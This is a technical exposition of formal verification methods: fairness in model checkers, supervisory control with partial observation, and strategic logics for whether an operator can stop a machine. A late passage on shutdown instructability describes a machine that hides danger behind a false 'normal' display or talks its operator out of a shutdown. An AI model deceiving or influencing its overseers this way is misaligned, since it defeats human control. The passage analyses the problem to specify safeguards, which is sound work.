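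According to the manual, MCK prompts the user about unfair states only before a game, and only when it has constructed the states one by one, which is practical for small models. A user whose specifications all pass may never see this warning. Similarly, when fairness is on in MCMAS, Lomuscio and colleagues select the state that refutes K_i φ from the fair states, so the tool would never return t.

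Some unfair reachable states are intentional, so MCK lets the user exclude them. An example in the manual encodes strong fairness for an action by adding a variable to the environment. At any moment, this variable can mark the action as never possible again. If the action later becomes possible, the variable enters a state that it never leaves and that violates the fairness condition. AG EF Q fails at these states although the design is sound. The designer should check that every reachable state of the original design is fair for at least one value of the added variable. If this holds and the agents cannot observe the variable, AG p and K_i p keep their truth values for every plain fact p about the original design.

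## What a supervisor with partial observation can enforce

The requirements so far apply to a finished design. If a check fails, the designer changes a protocol and checks again. In supervisory control, the designer starts with a system that can misbehave and a description of the desired behaviour, then determines whether an added component could enforce that behaviour. If one could, the theory also shows how to build it.

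Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that an anonymous reviewer for one journal said finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the paper, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*.

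### Controllability and blocking

The theory describes the system to be controlled, called the plant, by its events, which occur one at a time. A history is a finite sequence of events. Let L be the set of histories the plant can produce, and K the set the designer permits. Every beginning of a permitted history is also permitted.

A supervisor watches the plant and decides after each history which events to disable. It cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown or the loss of a message. It also cannot force an event to happen. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, define the central condition as follows:

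K is controllable if, for every w in K and every uncontrollable event σ, wσ is in K whenever it is in L.

The set K of permitted histories is controllable if a permitted history followed by an uncontrollable event that the plant allows is still permitted. A supervisor that sees every event can make the plant produce exactly the histories in K if and only if K is controllable and contains the empty history. After each permitted history, it disables the events that would lead out of K. It can disable all of them because K is controllable.

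A supervisor could satisfy many safety requirements by disabling everything, so the theory adds a non-blocking condition. The designer marks some histories of the plant as complete tasks. The supervised system is non-blocking if every history it can produce has a continuation that completes a task, which is the recoverability property AG EF done. Let S be the set of complete histories the designer wants, and let K contain these histories and all their beginnings. A non-blocking supervisor that yields exactly S exists if and only if K is controllable and S includes every history in K that is marked as complete.

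If K is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce a controllable subset of it. The union of controllable sets is controllable, so K always has a largest controllable subset, and a supervisor that enforces it restricts the plant no more than necessary. For example, if a machine may break down once it has started and K excludes breakdowns, this subset contains only the history in which the machine never starts.

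Ramadge and Wonham's example is a maze of five rooms with separate one-way doors for a cat and a mouse. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The two animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor needs only two states. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms it can return from.

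### A fault the supervisor cannot see

The maze supervisor observes every move. In many plants the supervisor cannot observe some events, and controllability is then not enough to guarantee that it can enforce a specification. For example, a boiler might have three events: its water pump fails (f), the building calls for heat (o) and the burner lights (c).

```
            o               c
start ────────────→ • ────────────→ •   permitted
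  │
  f  (unseen)
  ↓         o               c
  • ────────────→ • ────────────→ •     forbidden
```

The longest histories are o·c and f·o·c. The burner is allowed to light (c) after o but not after f·o, when no water is flowing. The supervisor observes o and c but not f, and it can disable only c.

K contains every history except f·o·c. K is controllable because the only step out of it is c, which the supervisor can disable. If the supervisor could see f, it would disable c after f·o and leave it enabled after o. But it observes only o in both cases, so it has to make the same decision.

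The missing condition is observability, which Schmidt's *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* states for pairs of histories. It applies to any two permitted histories s and s′ that look the same to the supervisor, and to any controllable event σ. If σ can follow s in the plant and s′σ is permitted, then sσ must be permitted too. Here s = f·o, s′ = o and σ = c violate the condition. A supervisor with partial observation can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

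The boiler's supervisor must therefore either leave c enabled after a call for heat, in which case the boiler may fire without water, or disable c, which is safe but means the boiler never heats the building. Disabling c also blocks the system if a call for heat with a working pump is complete only when the burner lights, because the supervised boiler then gets stuck after o. No other rule can help, because the supervisor has no further information to base it on. The designer has to install a sensor for the pump or accept one of these two outcomes.

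The boiler has a best safe supervisor, the one that disables c, but with partial observation a best safe supervisor may not exist. Suppose a supervisor can disable both the opening of a gas valve (u) and an ignition spark (c), but has no sensor on the valve. Each event can happen at most once, and the spark ends the process. The only forbidden sequence is u·c, in which the spark follows the opening. The supervisor can disable u and allow the spark, or disable c and allow the valve to open. Both choices are safe, and neither permits more than the other. Allowing both events would also allow u·c, because the supervisor cannot tell whether the valve has opened.

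The union of two observable sets need not be observable, so K may have no largest observable part. Wonham and colleagues consider this the reason observability has proved intractable for practical design. Researchers have introduced stricter conditions that unions preserve. The oldest of these, normality, lets the supervisor disable only events it can see, so it would rule out disabling the valve in this example.

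### Several supervisors

A large plant may have several supervisors, each able to observe some events and disable some events. If two or more control the same event, a fusion rule has to combine their decisions. The conjunctive rule allows the event only if all of these supervisors enable it, while the disjunctive rule allows it if at least one does.

Which rule works depends on how information is distributed between the supervisors. Suppose two supervisors can both disable a boiler's burner, and both see calls for heat. Either of two faults makes lighting the burner dangerous, and one supervisor sees only the first fault while the other sees only the second. The conjunctive rule works because either supervisor can veto when it sees a fault. The disjunctive rule fails because neither supervisor can safely approve lighting the burner even when there is no fault, since it can't rule out the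 fault it doesn't see.

In another boiler, the burner may light only if at least one of two inspectors has issued a permit, and each supervisor hears from only one inspector. Here the disjunctive rule works but the conjunctive rule fails. When no permit has been issued, each supervisor has to allow for a permit from the inspector it doesn't hear from, so neither can veto without sometimes blocking a permitted start.

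The corresponding conditions are called coobservability:

- For the conjunctive rule, whenever a controllable event would lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one, some supervisor that can disable the event must have enough information to object. This means that the event is not permitted after any history that looks the same to that supervisor.
- For the disjunctive rule, whenever a controllable event would lead to a permitted history, some supervisor that controls the event must have enough information to approve. This means that the event never leads from a permitted history to a forbidden one among the histories that look the same to that supervisor.

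A team of supervisors can enforce K under each rule if and only if K is controllable and satisfies that rule's condition. With a single supervisor, both conditions reduce to observability.

If one plant sometimes behaves like the boiler with two faults and sometimes like the boiler with permits, neither rule is enough, even when both supervisors see which case applies. They need conditional decisions such as "on, unless someone objects" and "off, unless someone approves". In *Do What You Know*, Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) analyse such an architecture, in which a supervisor can also answer "don't know". They point out that a supervisor that gives this answer may still know something useful. In the case with two faults, for example, a supervisor that has seen no fault doesn't know whether the burner may light, but it knows that if the burner must stay off, the other supervisor knows this.

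### Supervisors that know

The definitions of observability and coobservability compare sets of histories, but people usually explain them in terms of what the supervisors know. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) formalizes this explanation by treating each supervisor as an agent whose local state is the sequence of events it has seen. Following the rule in the title, a supervisor disables an event if it knows that the event is illegal, and otherwise leaves it enabled.

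They first required that for every event, some supervisor that can disable it should know whether it is legal. They credit Joseph Halpern with pointing out that this is too strong. In the boiler with two faults, when neither fault has occurred, no supervisor knows that the burner is allowed to light, but the veto rule still correctly lets it light because no supervisor vetoes it.

The final condition, Kripke-observability, requires that for every history and every event, either the event cannot occur, it is legal, or some supervisor that can disable it knows that it is illegal. This condition includes controllability, because no supervisor can disable an uncontrollable event, so any such event that can occur must be legal.

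Read literally, the condition is still slightly too strong, because it covers every history of the plant, including those that a working supervisor prevents. Suppose the boiler has a sensor for the pump, and lighting the burner without water may be followed by an explosion, which nobody can disable. The supervisor prevents the explosion by disabling c after f·o. Kripke-observability still fails, because the condition also covers f·o·c, after which the explosion is possible and illegal.

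Aucher (2014), in *Supervisory Control Theory in Epistemic Temporal Logic*, avoids this problem and expresses all the conditions as formulas for a model checker. The model combines the plant with an automaton for the permitted behaviour. The proposition "safe" means that the history so far is permitted. The formula [σ]φ means that if σ can occur next, φ holds after it, and ⟨σ⟩φ means that σ can occur next and φ holds after it. The formula [uc]safe means that the present history is permitted and remains so after any finite sequence of uncontrollable events. Each formula below has to hold at every moment of every run, and those that mention σ have to hold for every controllable event σ:

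| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| controllability | safe → [uc]safe | uncontrollable events never lead out of the permitted behaviour |
| observability | (safe ∧ ⟨σ⟩¬safe) → K [σ]¬safe | if σ would now break the rules, the supervisor knows it |
| conjunctive coobservability | (safe ∧ ⟨σ⟩¬safe) → ⋁ K_i [σ]¬safe | if σ would now break the rules, some supervisor that can disable σ knows it |
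| disjunctive coobservability | ⟨σ⟩safe → ⋁ K_i (safe → [σ]safe) | if σ is possible and permitted now, some supervisor that controls σ knows that it keeps a permitted history permitted |

In the last two rows, ⋁ ("or") ranges over the supervisors that can disable σ. Another formula covers the condition on complete tasks, which is that a permitted history completes a task of the plant exactly when it completes one of the tasks the designer wants.

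In the boiler with the hidden fault, the observability formula fails after f·o. The burner could then light, which would break the rules, but the supervisor doesn't know this because it can't distinguish f·o from o alone, after which the burner is allowed to light.

Aucher also uses formulas to define the supervisors themselves. Each supervisor leaves the uncontrollable events enabled and decides about a controllable event σ by checking a formula after the history so far:

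- A supervisor that sees everything allows σ if [σ]safe holds.
- A supervisor with partial observation allows σ if K (safe → [σ]safe) holds, which means it knows that σ will not break the rules unless they are already broken.
- Under the conjunctive rule, supervisor i allows σ unless K_i [σ]¬safe holds.
- Under the disjunctive rule, supervisor i allows σ only if K_i (safe → [σ]safe) holds.

The inner "safe →" matters because K ranges over all histories of the plant, including those the supervisor has prevented. Without it, the supervisor would have to guard against violations that its earlier decisions have ruled out.

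These supervisors enforce exactly K when the conditions in the table hold. Otherwise, the designer can still ask for the best safe supervisor, which allows σ only if K [σ][uc]safe holds. This means the supervisor knows that σ is permitted and that no uncontrollable event can cause a violation afterwards. Aucher proves that, if the supervisor sees every event it can disable, a safe supervisor exists exactly when K [uc]safe holds at the start, and this rule gives the least restrictive one. For the boiler, that supervisor disables c after every call for heat.

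### One supervisor sees the fault, another controls the burner

Now suppose the boiler's powers are split between two supervisors. Supervisor 1 sees the pump fail but cannot disable anything. Supervisor 2 sees calls for heat and can disable the burner, but doesn't see the pump. After f·o, supervisor 1 knows that the burner must not light, but supervisor 2, the only one that can disable c, doesn't know this. Both versions of coobservability therefore fail.

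The failed formula suggests possible repairs. The designer can show supervisor 2 the pump, which makes K_2 [c]¬safe true after f·o, or give supervisor 1 a veto over the burner, which adds K_1 [c]¬safe to the disjunction. If neither is possible, the supervisors have to communicate.

Communication can help here because, after f·o, the two supervisors have distributed knowledge that the burner must stay off. Only one history of the plant is consistent with both a pump failure and a call for heat. Ricker and Rudie call the general condition distributed observability. It requires the supervisors to have distributed knowledge that an event is illegal whenever that event would break the rules.

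They also show that supervisors can pool their observations too late to tell whether an event is legal. In their example, supervisor 1 sees only event α, supervisor 2 sees only event β, and a third event γ is legal after α·β but illegal after β·α. Once both α and β have happened, the supervisors can tell each other what they saw, but neither knows which came first. Asking earlier helps only if the question arrives soon enough. If supervisor 1 asks as soon as it sees α, but β happens before the question arrives, supervisor 2 will answer that it has seen β, and supervisor 1 still can't tell whether β came before or after α.

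A single supervisor that saw both α and β could enforce K in this example. Aucher states a theorem that if a single supervisor with everyone's observations could enforce K, then K can also be enforced by a rule that allows an event when the group has distributed knowledge that a permitted history will stay permitted after that event. Ricker and Rudie's example contradicts the theorem as stated, because the rule would disable γ after α·β as well. To enforce K, the rule needs records that also show the order in which different supervisors' events occurred.

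The order causes no trouble in the boiler, but an unreliable line between the supervisors would. If supervisor 1 only sends a warning when the pump fails, and the warning is lost, supervisor 2 cannot tell the failed pump from a working one. It is safer for supervisor 2 to ask supervisor 1 about the pump after each call for heat and to keep the burner off until it hears that the pump is working. In this plant the pump cannot fail after the call for heat, so the answer stays true. If the question or the answer is lost, the boiler stays cold but does no harm.

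No general method exists for designing such communication when messages may be delayed. According to Wonham and colleagues, Stavros Tripakis proved in 2004 that the control problem for several communicating supervisors is undecidable in this case, even if the delay has a fixed limit. More restricted versions of the problem are solvable.

### What the supervisor remembers

Observability allows the supervisor to use everything it has seen, so Aucher's logic gives agents perfect recall but no clock. Most tools for CTLK instead base an agent's knowledge on its current local state, which can change the result of the observability check.

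In CTLK, let lit be true immediately after the burner lights. The observability condition for c then becomes:

AG ((safe ∧ EX (lit ∧ ¬safe)) → K AX (lit → ¬safe))

Suppose the supervisor has a sensor for the pump, but its local state contains only the most recent event it has seen. Its local state is then the same after f·o as after o alone. A tool that uses the current local state will report that the formula fails, although a supervisor that remembers f could enforce the requirement. If the designer adds a variable to this state that records whether the pump has failed, the formula becomes true.

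If the local state depends only on what the supervisor has observed, this check is conservative, like other checks that an agent knows something. K is observable whenever the formula holds, but if the formula fails, K may still be observable and the supervisor may only need more memory.

The designer can work out which variables to add by building an automaton for each supervisor, as Ritsuka and Rudie explain. The automaton tracks the supervisor's estimate, which is the set of states the plant might be in given what the supervisor has seen. Without a sensor, the estimate after a call for heat contains both the state reached by o and the one reached by f·o. If there is a sensor and the pump has failed, the estimate contains only the state reached by f·o. These estimates can replace the unlimited record of past events, provided the plant's state also shows whether the history was permitted.

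A plant with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such estimates, so the model may become much larger. A supervisor's estimate determines only what that supervisor knows about the plant. To reason about what one supervisor knows about another's knowledge, the designer would have to track estimates of estimates. The formulas in the table don't require this because none of them nests one knowledge operator inside another.

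### Controllers from temporal specifications

Basic supervisory control deals with finite histories, so it can enforce safety but not liveness. A non-blocking supervisor guarantees that a task can always be completed, but doesn't guarantee that it will be. Wonham and colleagues describe extensions to infinite behaviour, where the designer can require an event to happen eventually or infinitely often. In these extensions, a best supervisor may not exist even with full observation.

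The basic theory has still produced controllers for some large systems, including a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands and the patient support system of an MRI scanner, whose model has more than six billion states. But Wonham and colleagues report few realistic industrial applications. They blame engineers' lack of experience with automata and, more seriously, the lack of industrial-strength software.

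Other researchers generate controllers directly from temporal logic formulas, which are often easier to write than an automaton for the permitted behaviour. *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) applies this approach to a system with two groups of agents: a cooperating group, which the controller directs, and competitors, which it cannot influence. The designer gives an LTL formula and a probability, such as 0.9, and the method searches for a controller under which the system satisfies the formula with at least that probability. It translates the formula into an automaton and tests every possible controller with probabilistic model checking.

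The method returns a controller that maps the current state of the whole system to a joint action for the cooperating agents. In the boiler example, the controller would use the pump's state to keep the burner off after a pump failure, so nobody could build it without the missing sensor. The controller also has no memory beyond the current state. If a robot has to visit two sites infinitely often and returns to the same depot state after each trip, the controller will always send it to the same site.

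The number of candidate controllers also limits the method. With two possible joint actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million. The model also assigns fixed probabilities to competing agents' actions, so the guarantee holds against opponents who choose at random with those probabilities, but an opponent who deliberately works against the controller may do much better.

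## Whether an operator has a strategy, and not only luck

Huang and Cao's synthesis method gives a guarantee only against competitors who act at random with known probabilities. An operator who has to be able to stop a machine needs a guarantee that holds however the machine behaves. AG EF stopped means that every reachable state has some path to a stop. It does not give the operator this guarantee, because that path may depend on the machine and the environment happening to do what the operator needs.

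### A possible stop and an enforceable one

Take a machine with a stop button. In every round the operator presses the button or waits, and at the same moment the machine complies or ignores the button. Only one combination stops it:

| | machine complies | machine ignores |
|---|---|---|
| operator presses | stopped | running |
| operator waits | running | running |

AG EF stopped is true because the machine might stop when the operator presses the button. But the machine might also never respond to the button, and then the operator has no way to make it stop.

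Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed, replaces the path quantifiers A and E with ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, where Γ is a group of agents. A strategy for Γ fixes an action for each member in each state. Its outcomes are all the paths on which the members follow it and the other agents take any actions their protocols permit. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ is true if Γ has a strategy whose outcomes all reach a state where φ holds, and ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G and ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩[… U …] work in the same way. ATL with knowledge operators is called ATLK.

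While the machine is running, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false, because every operator strategy has an outcome in which the machine keeps ignoring the button. However, ⟨⟨operator, machine⟩⟩F stopped is true.

CTL's quantifiers A and E are the two extreme cases of group power. A is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, the power of a group with no members. In an interpreted system, where a joint action determines the next state, E is the power of all the agents and the environment acting together with full information. AG EF stopped is therefore too weak as a control requirement. Busard, Pecheur and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Memoryless Strategies under Partial Observability and Unconditional Fairness Constraints*, point out that the equivalence for E fails if a joint action can have several results. If an agent's only action may or may not lead to p, EX p holds but the agent has no strategy for X p.

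In a second version, the operator also has a power switch that stops the machine whatever it does. In a third, the machine can bypass the switch unless the operator uses it in the same round. After a bypass, the operator has only the button.

| Machine | AG EF stopped | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, at the start | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop button only | true | false | false |
| button and power switch | true | true | true |
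| power switch that the machine can bypass | true | true | false |

In the last row, the operator can stop the machine by cutting the power at once, but may lose this ability by waiting. The control requirement therefore needs AG in front.

If one side has no winning strategy, the other side may not have one either. Suppose that in each round the operator sends a stop signal on channel 1 or channel 2, and a jammer blocks one channel at the same moment. No rule guarantees that the operator gets through, because the jammer may happen to block the right channel every time. No rule guarantees that the jammer blocks every signal either, because the operator may at some point choose the open channel. An operator who chose the channel by tossing a coin in every round would eventually get through with probability one, provided the jammer could not predict the toss. However, the strategies considered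 here are deterministic, and Busard and colleagues leave random ones to future work.

### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one

ATL in its original form assumes that agents see the whole global state. Suppose a stop lever has to go left in mode L and right in mode R, and the wrong choice jams it for good. When an alarm sounds, the operator must move the lever one way or the other but cannot see the mode:

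```
mode L:   left → stopped     right → jammed
mode R:   left → jammed      right → stopped
```

AG EF stopped is false because the lever can jam. By the definition above, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped holds in the two initial states, before anyone has touched the lever, since moving it left in mode L and right in mode R always succeeds. But the operator cannot follow this strategy, because their local state is the same in both modes.

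A uniform strategy chooses the same action in any two states the agent cannot distinguish. The lever allows two such strategies, "always left" and "always right". The first succeeds from mode L and the second from mode R, so each mode has a uniform strategy that would work. The operator knows this, but doesn't know which one to use. The operator has a usable strategy only if a single uniform strategy succeeds from both modes.

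| What the strategy may depend on | Where it has to succeed | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped |
|---|---|---|
| the global state | from the actual state | true |
| the operator's local state | from the actual state | true |
| the operator's local state | from every state the operator cannot distinguish from the actual one | false |

Putting K_operator in front of the formula does not fix the first two readings. Under both, K_operator ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true because it only requires that each state the operator considers possible has some successful strategy, and that strategy can differ from state to state. Busard and colleagues adopt the third reading and credit Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek with showing that it captures the strategies agents can actually carry out.

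The most direct fix is to add a lamp that shows the mode. The operator's local states then differ between the two modes, so the strategy "left if the lamp shows L, right if it shows R" is uniform.

Another repair is to make the lever spring back after a wrong move instead of jamming. The operator can then try left first and right second, but this requires remembering the first attempt. A memoryless strategy, which depends only on the current local state, would keep moving the lever left. If the designer adds a variable for "left already tried" to the operator's local state, a memoryless uniform strategy succeeds. With unlimited memory and partial observation, no algorithm can decide in general whether a winning strategy exists.

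The designer could also station a colleague who sees the mode but cannot reach the lever. Whether the operator and colleague have a strategy to stop the machine depends on whether the logic lets them share their local states. Busard and colleagues let the members of a group pool their local states throughout, as if a single controller directed them, so the pair has a strategy. In ATL_ir, an older logic for memoryless strategies with partial information, each agent acts on its own local state, so the pair has no strategy unless the model includes a way for them to communicate. Pooling is therefore the wrong assumption for people who cannot talk to each other during an emergency.

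K_operator AF stopped is false even when the operator has a lamp and the right strategy, because the operator's protocol also permits the wrong move and K_operator covers the runs on which the operator makes it. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, solve this by including each agent's strategy in the global state. They write σ(i) for agent i's strategy, and D_{i,σ(i)} φ means that φ follows from i's local state and strategy together. D_{operator,σ(operator)} AF stopped is true for this operator. Their logic can also express that one agent knows which strategy another is using. Model checking for the full logic is EXPSPACE-complete, so it may need memory exponential in the size of the input, though polynomial memory is enough for some restricted forms.

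### What MCMAS counts as a strategy

The model checker MCMAS accepts ATLK formulas but does not require uniform strategies by default. Lomuscio and colleagues explain that an agent may then act differently in two global states in which its local state is the same, which allows an element of "guessing". For the lever, MCMAS would therefore report ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped as true. This result means that the operator might happen to choose the right moves whatever the others do, and a designer could easily mistake it for a guarantee.

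With the option *-uniform*, MCMAS instead generates a set of uniform models, in each of which an agent always does the same thing in the same local state. The system passes if at least one of these models satisfies the formula at every initial state. The lever example fails because the model with "left" fails from mode R and the model with "right" fails from mode L.

This definition works for a single strategic operator at the front of a formula but can mislead elsewhere. For the machine with a power switch that cannot be bypassed, both ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped and its negation pass. The formula passes because of the model in which the operator cuts the power, and its negation passes because of the model in which the operator always waits.

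The printed definition also doesn't exempt opponents from the restriction. If the tool fixed the machine's actions too, one of the models would contain a machine that always complies, and the stop button alone would seem to be enough. A designer can test whether the tool does this by checking the first machine in the table above, for which the correct answer is false.

When a formula holds, MCMAS can often return a witness that shows the strategy. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with the old Chinese story of the general Tian Ji, who races three horses against the king's. The king's horse wins any race between two horses of the same class, but Tian Ji knows that the king runs his horses from fastest to slowest. In the witness for ⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩F win, he runs his slowest horse against the king's fastest, his fastest against the king's second, and his second against the king's slowest, and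 so wins two of the three races.

### A channel that may drop the stop signal

Now suppose the machine stops whenever a stop signal arrives, but the signal travels over a wire that may fail in any round. The operator has no winning strategy, because the wire may fail in every round. The designer may want to assume, as in the bit transmission protocol, that the wire works infinitely often.

Busard and colleagues define a logic for this case, ATLK_irF. The letters i and r stand for imperfect information and imperfect recall (memoryless strategies), and F for fairness. In the notation used here, their definition is:

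⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ holds at s if Γ has a uniform strategy such that, from every state that Γ cannot distinguish from s, all *fair* outcomes satisfy ψ.

If the wire works infinitely often, the strategy "always press" satisfies the definition, because the wire will eventually work while the operator is pressing the button.

Fairness can make up for missing information. In the three-card game that Busard and colleagues also used in their 2013 paper, the player doesn't see the dealer's card. A player who holds an A should keep it if the dealer has a K and swap it if the dealer has a Q, but can't tell which card the dealer has, so no uniform strategy guarantees a win in a single round. But if the game repeats with a fair dealer, AF win is true, as before, so the player eventually wins a round with any uniform strategy.

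The choice of fairness condition matters more here than in CTL. Suppose the designer assumes that the stop signal eventually gets through, and writes this as the fairness condition {stopped}. The condition is realizable, because a path leads to "stopped" from every reachable state. But if the operator's strategy is never to press the button, the system never reaches "stopped", so the strategy has no fair outcomes. Any goal, including F false, then holds vacuously on all of its fair outcomes.

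Busard and colleagues call this the problem of vacuous strategies. The dealer in the card game also has a vacuous strategy. Always dealing the same cards makes every outcome unfair and so "ensures" that the player never wins. The earlier realizability check, AG EF Q for each fairness condition Q, does not detect the problem because it only shows that all the agents together can produce a fair path. The designer also has to check that the group cannot avoid fair paths by itself, that is, that ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F false is false.

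As another remedy, Busard and colleagues suggest considering only strategies with at least one fair outcome. This excludes the dealer's trick, but a strategy could still have one fair outcome that reaches the goal while making every outcome that misses the goal unfair.

A stricter definition would require the group to ensure that all outcomes are fair. This suits a group that is responsible for fairness, such as a scheduler, but the group then needs memory, as the robot did to visit two sites infinitely often. Busard and colleagues keep the weaker definition because fairness is usually an assumption about the environment.

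A fairness condition on another agent's choices is as doubtful here as it was for Bob's calls to Alice. If we required the machine with only a stop button to comply infinitely often, the strategy "always press" would succeed only because of that requirement.

The sources differ on whether MCMAS can check strategies under fairness. Busard and colleagues, citing a 2009 description of the tool, say it applies fairness only to temporal and knowledge operators. Lomuscio and colleagues, describing version 1.2.2, say it evaluates all operators on fair paths. They also say it generates ATL witnesses without fairness, so it cannot display a strategy that depends on the wire working.

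### The cost of uniformity

When the agents have full information, an algorithm can work backwards from the goal. It repeatedly adds the states in which the group has an action that leads into the set found so far, whatever the other agents do. Fairness complicates the calculation, but Busard and colleagues prove that it still takes only polynomial time.

This method does not work for uniform strategies, because the best action in one state may rule out the best action in another. Busard and colleagues therefore combine two operations. Filtering runs the full-information algorithm and discards moves that cannot belong to any winning strategy. Splitting takes a set of indistinguishable states that still has several possible actions and creates a separate case for each action.

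In the lever example, filtering discards "right in mode L" and "left in mode R". The remaining moves, "left in mode L" and "right in mode R", conflict because the operator cannot distinguish the modes, so the algorithm splits them into two cases. "Left" wins only from mode L, and "right" only from mode R. A case counts as successful in a state only if it also wins from every state that looks the same to the operator, so the algorithm rejects both.

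An agent with 30 local states and two actions in each has more than a billion uniform strategies. Model checking ATLK_irF is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can get instant answers to NP problems. Deciding whether a suitable uniform strategy exists is an NP problem because a proposed strategy can be checked quickly. A formula may require a separate search for each of its strategic operators.

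Busard and colleagues tested three ways of ordering the operations. The first splits everything and then filters each case, the second alternates between filtering and splitting, and the third filters once, splits everything and filters again. They tested them on a larger version of the card game and a repeated version of Tian Ji's race, in which the king may run his horses in any order and Tian Ji does not see which order the king has chosen. The fairness condition is that the king uses every order infinitely often.

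| Question | States | Full information | Split, then filter | Alternate | Filter, split, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the player eventually win? (7 cards) | 2,696 | 2.5 s | 7 min 3 s | 13 min 34 s | 7 min 15 s |
| The same with 9 cards | 18,442 | 31 s | over 30 min | over 30 min | over 30 min |
| Can Tian Ji eventually win? (4 horses) | 409 | 1.7 s | over 30 min | over 30 min | over 30 min |
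| Can a player who holds card 1 keep it? (9 cards) | 18,442 | 25 s | over 30 min | 48 s | 26 s |
| Can Tian Ji run his slowest horse first? (4 horses) | 409 | 1.0 s | 29 min 38 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |

In the first three rows, every uniform strategy wins because of fairness, so filtering discards very little and the algorithms examine a great many strategies that all succeed. In the last two rows, only a few states and actions can satisfy the goal, so filtering first saves most of the work. The program was a prototype, and Busard and colleagues used the times only to compare the algorithms. Requiring uniform strategies still made a model with 409 states too hard to check in half an hour.

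Later algorithms avoid some of this work. One approach considers only the decisions an agent could face from the initial states, and another stops as soon as it finds a winning strategy. The doctoral thesis *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) often avoids the exact calculation by computing a lower and an upper bound for the truth of an ATL_ir formula. The formula is true if the lower bound is true, and false if the upper bound is false. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

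Ability with full information is a simple example of an upper bound, since an operator who cannot stop a machine while seeing everything cannot stop it while seeing less. Such a bound may not settle the question. In the lever example, the operator could stop the machine with full information, so the bound is true although the formula is false.

Kurpiewski also searches for strategies directly and discards a partial strategy if another one is at least as good. His tool, STV, implements these methods, and he applies it to bridge endgames, teams of drones and the voting protocol Selene. He reports that the methods are often several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools, and that they verified some models with millions of states that exact methods could not handle.

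Some recent work does not require strategies to be uniform. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus*, combine ATL and knowledge operators in a logic called ATLE and check a model with five global states, which represents two drones and a ground station. Strategies in ATLE depend on the global state, so an operator could choose the lever's direction based on the hidden mode.

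Another problem with their printed definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F is that, in states where the strategy leaves the move to agents outside A, it requires only that *some* choice by those agents leads to the goal. The formula can therefore hold merely because opponents could cooperate, as with EF. Their definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G does consider every choice by the other agents, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ expresses a guarantee with G but only a possibility with F. Anyone who uses ATLE for a stop requirement would have to correct the definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F.

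### Power to stop and good use of it

Suppose an operator has a power switch that the machine cannot bypass, so AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true even when only uniform strategies are allowed. The operator relies on a display that the machine controls and that always shows "normal". The formula is still true, because cutting the power works in every state. But the operator never learns of a danger and so has no reason to cut the power.

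The formula describes only what the operator's protocol permits, not what the operator will do. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's 2023 paper on advanced AI systems, *Human Control*, treats obedience to a shutdown instruction as only one part of control. The condition it proposes, shutdown instructability, also requires the human to be vigilant, which means asking for a shutdown when one is needed. A system that obeys every instruction can still fail this condition by keeping the human uninformed or influencing their decision.

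ATLK can express part of what is missing. Let "danger" mean that harm will follow unless someone stops the machine. Two further requirements are then:

- AG (danger → A[¬harm U (K_operator danger ∨ stopped)]): the operator learns of any danger before harm occurs, unless the machine has already stopped.
- AG (K_operator danger → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩[¬harm U stopped]): an operator who knows of a danger can stop the machine before harm occurs.

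The display that always shows "normal" violates the first requirement if danger can lead to harm. The second requirement rules out a switch that works too late. The two requirements together still do not guarantee that the operator will act. A machine might report the danger truthfully and then persuade the operator that a shutdown would cost too much. Both formulas could remain true even if nobody used the switch, because the operator would still know about the danger and have a strategy for stopping the machine.

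## How a model checker decides these formulas, and at what cost

The requirement that the operator learns of any danger before harm occurs has a knowledge operator inside an until formula inside AG. A model checker evaluates such nested formulas from the inside out. It computes the set of reachable states where each smallest subformula is true, then uses these sets to compute the sets for larger subformulas. The system satisfies the whole formula if the last set contains every initial state. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an efficient version of this labelling algorithm for CTL, and Lomuscio and colleagues extended it to knowledge and strategies in MCMAS.

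### Labelling the states

The model's labelling gives the sets for atomic propositions. Negation takes the complement of a set, and conjunction takes the intersection of two. For time, three operators are enough:

- EX φ: take every state with an arrow into the set for φ.
- E[φ U ψ]: start with the set for ψ. Add every φ-state that has an arrow into the set built so far, and repeat until nothing new appears.
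- EG φ: start with the set for φ. Remove every state that has no arrow into what remains, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

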